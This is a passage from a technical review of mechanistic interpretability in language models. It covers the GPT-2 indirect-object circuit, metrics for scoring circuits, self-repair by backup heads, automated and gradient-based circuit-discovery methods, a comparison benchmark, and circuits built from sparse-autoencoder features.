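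The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", not the first, so they must get the first one's position from other heads. Patching the paths into their values identified two groups of heads that supply it. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads in small models, where they continue repeated text by predicting "B" after "A B … A". Induction heads depend on previous token heads, which record the preceding word at each word. Wang and colleagues found two of these by patching the paths into the induction heads' keys. Reversing the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the names produced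 less than 8%.

| Class | Heads | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | from "went" to the first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | from the second "John" to the first | position of the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | from the second "John" to "went" | position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | from the end to the second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
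| Name mover | 3 | from the end to "Mary" | the name "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | from the end to the names | a lower logit for the name |
| Backup name mover | 8 | varies | mostly "Mary", once the name movers are gone |

If the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right answer should make the model fail. When the researchers inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one about the gift, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original task. Mentioning John again instead did not raise the error rate, so the added sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

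The account also has a large gap because it covers only attention heads and does not explain what the MLP blocks contribute. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little damage, but removing all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit depends on them.

### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Later work usually reports this as a ratio. Write $m(M)$ for the metric on the whole model $M$, $m(C)$ for the metric with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the metric with everything ablated:

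$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ matters when the fully ablated model still favours the right answer. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 2 and the circuit 3, the circuit recovers half of the behaviour. Without the subtraction, the result would be three quarters.

Completeness uses the same ratio for the circuit's complement, meaning the model with the circuit itself ablated:

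$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Arora and colleagues note that a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because little of the behaviour should remain without the circuit.

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness without the $m(\varnothing)$ terms. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences from the same template, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name plays which role. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

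A smaller circuit did even better on this test. It had 13 heads, half as many, with no backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was only 0.1 below the whole model's. A circuit can score well on faithfulness despite missing heads, because the effects of omitting heads that help and heads that hurt can cancel out. Removing just the two negative heads from the full circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above that of the whole model.

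The original test of completeness was stricter than the ratio. Imagine a model with two parallel mechanisms, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit containing one of them is perfectly faithful, but if a researcher knocks that mechanism out, the model still works and the circuit does not. Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit and the model to stay similar after the removal of any subset $K$ of the circuit's heads:

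$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. On random subsets and whole classes of heads, the gap between circuit and model was small for the full circuit and large for the cut-down version. But a search that chose heads one by one to make the full circuit's gap as large as possible found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not tell from them what the circuit was missing.

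The completeness ratio checks only the case where $K$ is the entire circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this simpler check because sampling too few subsets may give unreliable results. However, a circuit can pass this check and still fail for some smaller subset, as the indirect-object circuit did under the targeted search.

Wang and colleagues also required minimality, meaning that removing each head should make a difference once some other set of heads has been removed. Every head passed, changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though the change was only slightly larger than that for several backup heads.

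Researchers still use the three criteria. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies them to a much larger set of heads. A first set of 79 kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer, and a final set of 189 produced a larger margin than the intact model, because the omitted heads, on balance, reduced it.

All these scores are averages over many prompts, so they can hide failures on some prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 indirect-object prompts and counted a success only if the next word was the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7%. When the object John gave was "the keys", it failed 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the seven other objects. Nothing in the 26-head circuit concerns the object, so the circuit can't explain this difference.

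### Years and repeated text

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced a circuit that relies mainly on MLP blocks. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. The metric was the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, and the model averaged 81.7%. For the corrupted input, the researchers changed the start year to one ending in 01.

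Path patching pointed to a few attention heads that bring the start year to the end of the prompt, and to the MLP blocks in the last four layers. The blocks in layers 9 and 10 directly raise the logits of later years. Hanna and colleagues then tested the edges as well as the nodes by sending clean information only along the circuit's edges and corrupted information along all the others. The score was 72.7%, or 89.5% of the original score, and doing the reverse gave −36.6%. The score can fall below zero because components that receive "01" promote every year after 01, including those before 32.

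Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. They write out the model so that each path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each adding its result to the stream, has four:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test whether only certain paths matter, a researcher gives the copies on those paths the clean input and all other copies a corrupted one. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

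They tried this on the simple account of induction heads given above, in a small model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. The account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's prediction errors. Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and so pass on a second copy of the current word. When the researchers included these paths, the figure rose to 48.6%. The measure is strict, since it counts every deviation on every token, but the result shows that a plausible account of a well-known mechanism can leave out much of what it does.

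### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any copies of the ordinary ones. They removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching without the name movers, they found that other heads were now writing the right name to the output. They kept the eight with the largest effects, only four of which had closely resembled name movers beforehand. Both negative name movers also lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it.

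This kind of compensation makes ablation understate what a component does. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference on their prompts by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. As in the $\max(a,b)$ example, ablating either group alone hides its importance.

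McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters answering 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, with the total effect, which is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the model recompute. In most layers the total effect was smaller, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

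Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so there must be another cause, at least in that model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) showed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that self-repair also occurs when single heads are ablated on ordinary text, across several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model overcorrected. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than from other components taking over. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head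 tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that most of the components that seem to step in were opposing the ablated component all along, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. To test this, they changed an upstream signal by degrees, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to its reverse ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much a later component contributed to the answer at each step. A true backup should stay at its resting level until the signal is lost and then switch on. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line:

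$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ counteracts the signal even when nothing has been ablated. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Of the ten indirect-object heads that the intervention could reach, seven fitted the line, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence that much self-repair needs no special backup mechanism. The explanation may not cover all self-repair, since three of the ten heads did not fit the line and the researchers had selected the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words related to truth.

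On either account, a researcher who tests components only in the intact model will miss some that matter. Gong and colleagues propose measuring each component's effect before and after removing the known part of the circuit, then ranking components by how much their effect grows. This resembles the test that Kadu and colleagues ran on a pair of heads. The ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score using the intact model alone was 0.665. The method works only if the researcher already knows which main components to remove.

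### Slow work and heads with several jobs

Tracing a circuit by hand was slow because researchers had to decide which corrupted prompts to use, which receiver to examine next and what each head's attention pattern meant. Wang and colleagues studied a task chosen for its simplicity in a 12-layer model, but still lacked time for some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, they found that some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names, which suggested a more complicated mechanism. This slowness led researchers to start automating the search for important edges in 2023.

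Most attention heads seem to do several things, a second problem that automation could not solve. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers inspected the ten features most associated with each head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads perform at least two different tasks. Ten features are a small sample, so the researchers checked one head, 10.2, without using features. On datasets for two different tasks, ablating it did more damage than ablating any other head in its layer. Wang and colleagues had listed the same head as a backup name mover.

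A circuit made of such heads may not be specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. They found that the circuits for different tasks shared most of their parts, and that ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task about as much as ablating its own. A task may also have more than one circuit, since Makou and colleagues found different circuits that carry out the same computation.

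The names of the heads also give little detail about the information that passes between them. Wang and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads send a position signal. It probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John", because adding words to the start of the sentence left the result unchanged. They could not determine exactly what the signal contains, because the smallest unit in their graph was a whole head, whose output can carry several concepts at once.

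## Automating the search for circuits, 2023 to 2025

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divided the work of finding a circuit into three steps: choosing a behaviour, prompts and a metric; choosing the units that make up the graph; and patching until only the important connections remain. The paper automated the third step, but researchers still had to choose the prompts and work out what the remaining components did. Others soon replaced most patching runs with estimates from gradients. This made it feasible to score millions of internal values, but the estimates can be badly wrong.

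### Removing edges one at a time

The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the whole graph and works backwards:

1. It takes the output node first, then the other nodes in order from the last layer to the first.
2. For each edge into the current node, it replaces the value on that edge with the value from the corrupted run. Edges that it has already removed keep their corrupted values.
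3. It measures how much further this moves the output from that of the intact model. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, averaged over the prompts. If $G$ is the whole model and $H$ is what remains of the graph, ACDC removes an edge $e$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

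A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Each test takes account of the edges already removed, which matters when a model has redundant parts. In the earlier example of $\max(a,b)$, testing each value in the intact model would discard both. ACDC discards the one it tests first and keeps the other, because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit works but omits the redundant value, and which value it keeps depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results on one task.

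For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. The total is higher than the 11,000 given earlier because it treats a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. Researchers had already found all 68 edges by hand, and these covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. On the indirect-object task, one run kept nine heads, which were enough to do the task and all belonged to the 26-head manual circuit. It missed the two negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered them, along with several heads outside the manual circuit. When the researchers used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold, as expected, since removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit improves the logit difference.

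The choice of metric strongly affected ACDC's results. Conmy and colleagues treated the manual circuits as correct and scored how well ACDC separated their edges from the rest across many thresholds, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. ACDC scored 0.85 on greater-than and 0.87 on indirect objects with KL divergence, but 0.46 and 0.59 with each task's own metric. The 68-edge circuit came from a run with the task's own metric at one threshold, so it is better evidence of what ACDC can find than of what it usually finds. The manual circuits are also an imperfect standard because they probably include unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

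Every test requires running the model on all the prompts. The nine-head run took eight minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. It used 50 prompts and did not split the heads into queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

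### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by assuming that the metric changes in a straight line as an internal value changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes the method, which he developed while at Anthropic. Let $m(a)$ be the metric when one internal value is $a$ and the model recomputes everything after it. Patching moves $a$ from its clean value to its corrupted value. For a small move, the slope at the starting point gives a good approximation:

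$$m(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx m(a_{\text{clean}}) + (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

Subtracting $m(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides gives an estimate of the indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

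If the gradient is 0.5 and the corrupted value is 4 higher than the clean one, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 4 = 2. When $a$ is a vector, the product is a dot product.

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the clean and corrupted values of every node, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Training uses the same backward procedure to find how each weight affects the model's errors, but here the gradients are for activations instead of weights. Li and Subramani write the remaining arithmetic as a single line of code. Nanda took the gradient in the corrupted run, which estimates the effect of denoising, but the method works in both directions.

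A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four. Patching a million features one by one would take a million forward passes, about 250,000 times as much. Nanda's example is GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching. He concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch each head at all positions together and then look more closely at only the important heads.

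Attribution patching's estimates within a layer also add up, so an MLP block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. But real effects often do not add up, as the tests of causal tracing showed. Each estimate describes a change to one value with nothing else altered, so attribution patching is poorly suited to studying how several components work together.

Nanda found that attribution patching gave accurate estimates for attention heads in GPT-2 small but poor ones for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Replacing the whole stream at one position is a large change, whereas a straight-line approximation works best for small ones. The first MLP block seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. The embeddings of different words are separate points, and nothing guarantees that the model behaves smoothly between them. Nanda therefore recommends using attribution patching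 to find candidates and real patching to check them. For this purpose, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one.

The approximation error is sometimes useful. When a researcher patches a name mover head, backup heads can compensate, so actual activation patching shows little effect. Because the backup heads respond in a strongly nonlinear way, Nanda expects a linear estimate to still flag the name mover as important.

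*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the idea to edges. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the output of $u$ by the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. It keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. Syed and colleagues compared the results with circuits found manually for identifying indirect objects, greater-than comparisons and completing Python documentation. EAP matched the manual circuit better than ACDC on two of the three tasks and used a small fraction of the compute.

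EAP can evidently rank edges usefully even when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate. In the small model used for the Python task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects, and the researchers judged that the scores overstated those effects by about a factor of two. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone, at least on the Python task, so the researchers suggested using the two in sequence.

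### When the gradient is zero

A gradient describes the metric only near the point where it is taken. Suppose that $m(a) = \min(a, 1)$, so that raising $a$ increases the metric up to 1 and then has no further effect. Let the clean value be 3 and the corrupted value 0. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the curve is flat at $a = 3$, and the estimate is

$$(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$$

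Attribution patching would miss this value completely. Taking the gradient at the corrupted value, where the slope is 1, gives −3, three times too large.

Similarly, when an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, a small change to its query barely affects the attention weights, although a large change could redirect them. EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric, because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so its gradient is zero for every edge.

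Integrated gradients, a method that researchers first developed for measuring the importance of inputs, averages the slope along the whole path between the two values:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \int_0^1 m'\big(a_{\text{corrupted}} + t\,(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\big)\, dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is ⅓, and multiplying it by −3 gives −1, the true effect. The result is exact for any reasonably smooth curve, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a few steps. With ten equal steps starting from the corrupted value, they would measure the slope at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. Four of these points lie below 1, so the average slope is 0.4 and the estimate is −1.2. If the ten points run from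 0.3 to 3 instead, only three lie below 1, and the estimate is −0.9.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this with EAP to make EAP-IG. Following a separate path for every edge would be slow, so they blend the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in five steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. EAP-IG therefore takes about five times as much compute as EAP, however many edges there are. It is no longer exact, because blending the prompts changes every internal value at once, while patching an edge changes only that edge and what follows from it. Marks and colleagues use a slower variant that blends the activations one layer at a time.

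On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits. The difference was largest for subject–verb agreement and for naming the category of an object. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP selected many heads that had no incoming edges in the circuit, and it gave too little weight to the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. On the indirect-object task, with the logit difference as the metric, EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

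The reason for the improvement is less clear than the $\min(a,1)$ example suggests. The EAP-IG scores correlated better with real patching effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, but their total error was not consistently smaller and they did not rank the full set of edges better. Their advantage was mainly among the 50 or so most important edges, which matter most to a small circuit.

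Hanna and colleagues also showed that overlap with a known circuit is a poor test. They compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming an object's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The overlap was 0.58, measured as the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either. The category circuit, which was much larger, had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. An overlap score counts all edges equally, even though a few can be indispensable. Faithfulness is a more direct test, but it is not always independent of the search. EAP-IG can use KL divergence as its metric, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that this optimises the same quantity researchers typically use to judge the finished circuit.

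Others tried to correct the estimate instead of averaging it. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of cases in which attribution patching misses important components, and changed the calculation in two places to address them. They recommend using AtP\* as a filter before real patching, and provide a way to bound the probability that the filter has missed something. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. Such corrections generally add a term for how the slope changes. That term would not help with $\min(a,1)$ if taken at the clean value, $a = 3$, because the slope and curvature are both zero there.

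### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass, like ordinary attribution patching, but changes how that pass treats the nonlinear parts of the model. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, still start with the difference between the corrupted and clean values. They then multiply it by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among the parts that contributed to it. For transformers, the rules are:

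- **Normalisation:** RelP treats the factor that rescales the residual stream as a constant.
- **Activation functions:** common ones multiply their input by a gate, a number that depends on the input. RelP holds the gate at its current value.
- **Attention:** the attention weights become constants, so that only the copied content receives credit. The researchers list this rule but did not use it in their experiments.
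- **Products:** some models multiply two signals together inside their MLP blocks. RelP halves the gradient through the product.

The last rule prevents double counting. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each signal by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for one and 3 × 2 = 6 for the other, a total of 12. Halving both brings the total back to 6.

Freezing a gate also avoids the zero gradient in the earlier example. One can write $\min(a,1)$ as $a$ times a gate, which is ⅓ at $a = 3$. With the gate frozen, the slope is ⅓ and the estimate is (0 − 3) × ⅓ = −1, which is correct. But the estimate is correct only because the corrupted value is 0. If it were 1, the frozen gate would give about −0.67, while integrated gradients would give the true effect, zero.

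Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. For the residual stream in GPT-2 small, it was 0.75 for attribution patching and 0.97 for RelP. RelP usually gained less on attention outputs, where attribution patching already worked well in most of the models, and it did slightly worse than attribution patching in GPT-2 small. RelP's correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, at 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.23 to 0.47 for attribution patching. It is unclear how well RelP would work on much larger models. In a test on SAE features, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

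### Learning which edges to keep

While these estimates score each edge separately, mask-based methods search for a whole set of edges at once. They give each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean-run and ablated values. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together, rewarding outputs close to the original model's and penalising the number of edges kept. At the end, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1. Methods based on the information bottleneck are similar, but they add noise to internal values and learn how much noise can be added to each one before the output gets worse.

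Learning a mask is slower than computing gradient scores, and optimisation may create a circuit that the model does not use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this second problem by applying circuit-finding methods to networks with scrambled weights. Mask learning could partly reproduce the target behaviour in these networks, especially with zero ablation, which suggests that it is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

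### A common benchmark

By 2025 there were many methods for finding circuits, but researchers had mostly tested each on one or two tasks, with different metrics. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare them under the same conditions. One track tests how well methods find the circuit behind a task. The other tests how well they find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Both tracks use indirect-object sentences, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The second also uses facts about cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and a small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

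The circuit track measures faithfulness at many sizes, so that a method cannot win by choosing a convenient threshold. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, and higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may outperform the whole model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from matching the model, including its weaknesses, and 0 is best. Both metrics are integrals over the proportion of edges kept, and they weight every proportion equally. Circuits with less than a tenth of the edges, which are the easiest to interpret, therefore account for only a tenth of the range.

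The table gives some of Mueller and colleagues' results. The first three columns show CMD, and the last shows how well each method identified the edges of the known circuit, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
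| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended prompts had the best average across all the tests. Surprisingly, real patching did worse than its approximations everywhere except on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they could only run it on fewer examples. They also note that patching measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating thousands of edges together. But the approximations also measure edges separately, and the learned mask, which considers edges jointly, was not the best method either. Circuits of whole nodes scored poorly because including a node means including all its outgoing edges.

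Later entries improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods, none of which was best on every test. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended prompts. Nikankin and colleagues removed edges that helped on one sample of prompts and hurt on another, and obtained circuits very close to the full model on most tests. On multiple choice in Llama 3.1, though, their CMD was 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

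In the variable track, researchers apply the swap test of Geiger and colleagues to part of an internal vector. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted outcome, except on the indirect-object task, which uses a logit-based error. Distributed alignment search, which learns the right directions by training on such swaps, did best overall. SAE features did no better than the individual coordinates of the original vector, which the benchmark calls neurons, though they are not the MLP neurons described earlier. When the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, swaps in Gemma 2 gave the predicted result 77% of the time with the learned directions, 63% with the plain coordinates and 51% with the SAE features, averaged across layers. The scores for features and coordinates were closer on facts about cities.

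This comparison was reasonably fair to the features, because Mueller and colleagues used the same supervised procedure to select features and coordinates. It tested only variables that people had proposed in advance, which a model may not use. For example, no method found convincing evidence of a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. The track also tested only whether features isolate a single variable, not whether they make good circuits. Researchers had begun testing features in circuits in 2024, using the same gradient estimates to score SAE features as nodes.

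## The first circuits made of features, 2024

Marks and colleagues combined SAEs with circuit discovery by searching for circuits whose nodes are features instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. They wanted a method for behaviours whose mechanism nobody had guessed, so they couldn't use swap tests, which start from a proposed algorithm.

### Features and errors as nodes

SAE features are not part of the model's own computation. Marks and colleagues made them part of it by replacing each activation with the SAE's rewriting of it, error included. The two are equal, so the model's output stays the same. But the model now computes its answer from the feature activations $f_i$ and the error $\varepsilon$, and a researcher can patch any of them or take a gradient with respect to it. In Pythia-70M, which has six layers, they did this in 19 places: the embeddings and, in every layer, the attention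 output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The search then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted inputs and record every feature activation and every error.
2. Estimate the indirect effect of each one, using integrated gradients with ten steps. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream.
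3. Average the estimates over the prompts and keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. If all the prompts follow one template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes.
4. Estimate the effect of each edge between the remaining nodes, and keep the edges that exceed a second threshold.

The score of an edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$ is a product of two gradients and the change in $u$:

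$$\mathrm{IE}(u \to d) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

If $u$ is 3 higher in the corrupted run, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 2 to the metric, then the edge from $u$ to $d$ has a score of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. For edges between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, Marks and colleagues subtract the influence that passes through attention and MLP features, because those features have edges of their own. Suppose each unit of $u$ adds 0.9 to $d$ in total, including some influence through an MLP feature. If each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to that feature, and each unit of the feature adds 0.6 to $d$, this route accounts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which leaves 0.6 for the direct edge.

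Without the errors, the method would be simpler, but the circuit would describe a different and worse model. Replacing the residual stream after one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's average prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer, and using all 19 reconstructions together would raise it further. Keeping the errors also shows where an SAE missed something the behaviour depends on, because the error there has a large effect. But nobody can interpret an error node, because it is a whole vector that may carry many concepts at once.

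### Subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence. The simplest kind starts with a subject such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". The harder kinds have another noun between the subject and its verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do".

For comparison, Marks and colleagues built circuits from the individual coordinates of the same activations. Arora and colleagues later reran the comparison with MLP neurons instead. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 coordinates to explain half. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the numbers were about 500 and 50,000. Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on prompts they had not used to find them. The scores cover only the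 last two thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the new prompts contained different ones.

Counting nodes also favors the features, because an error node counts as one node even though it holds an entire vector. So the researchers repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit could be. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. The small circuits evidently rely on information in the residual stream that the features don't capture.

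The completeness test was more favourable. Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's preference for the right verb, even with every error left in place. The same result took hundreds of coordinates in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma 2. The model therefore can't get agreement right from the errors alone, although it needs them to work properly.

Raters also found the features easier to interpret than coordinates. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave random coordinates an average of 32.6, random features 52.8, and the features most important for agreement across a relative clause 62.3. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and a broader group would probably have disagreed more.

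The most detailed example is the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues set the threshold high enough to leave only 86 nodes. They describe two pathways:

- Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and these feed features that promote matching verb forms in general.
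- The second pathway starts from the same detectors. Other features detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and attention carries the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb.

More than 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars", so Pythia-70M seems to handle both kinds of interruption in much the same way. The corresponding circuit in Gemma 2 has 223 nodes and similar pathways. It also has features that track whether the current phrase's main noun is singular or plural and stay active until the phrase ends.

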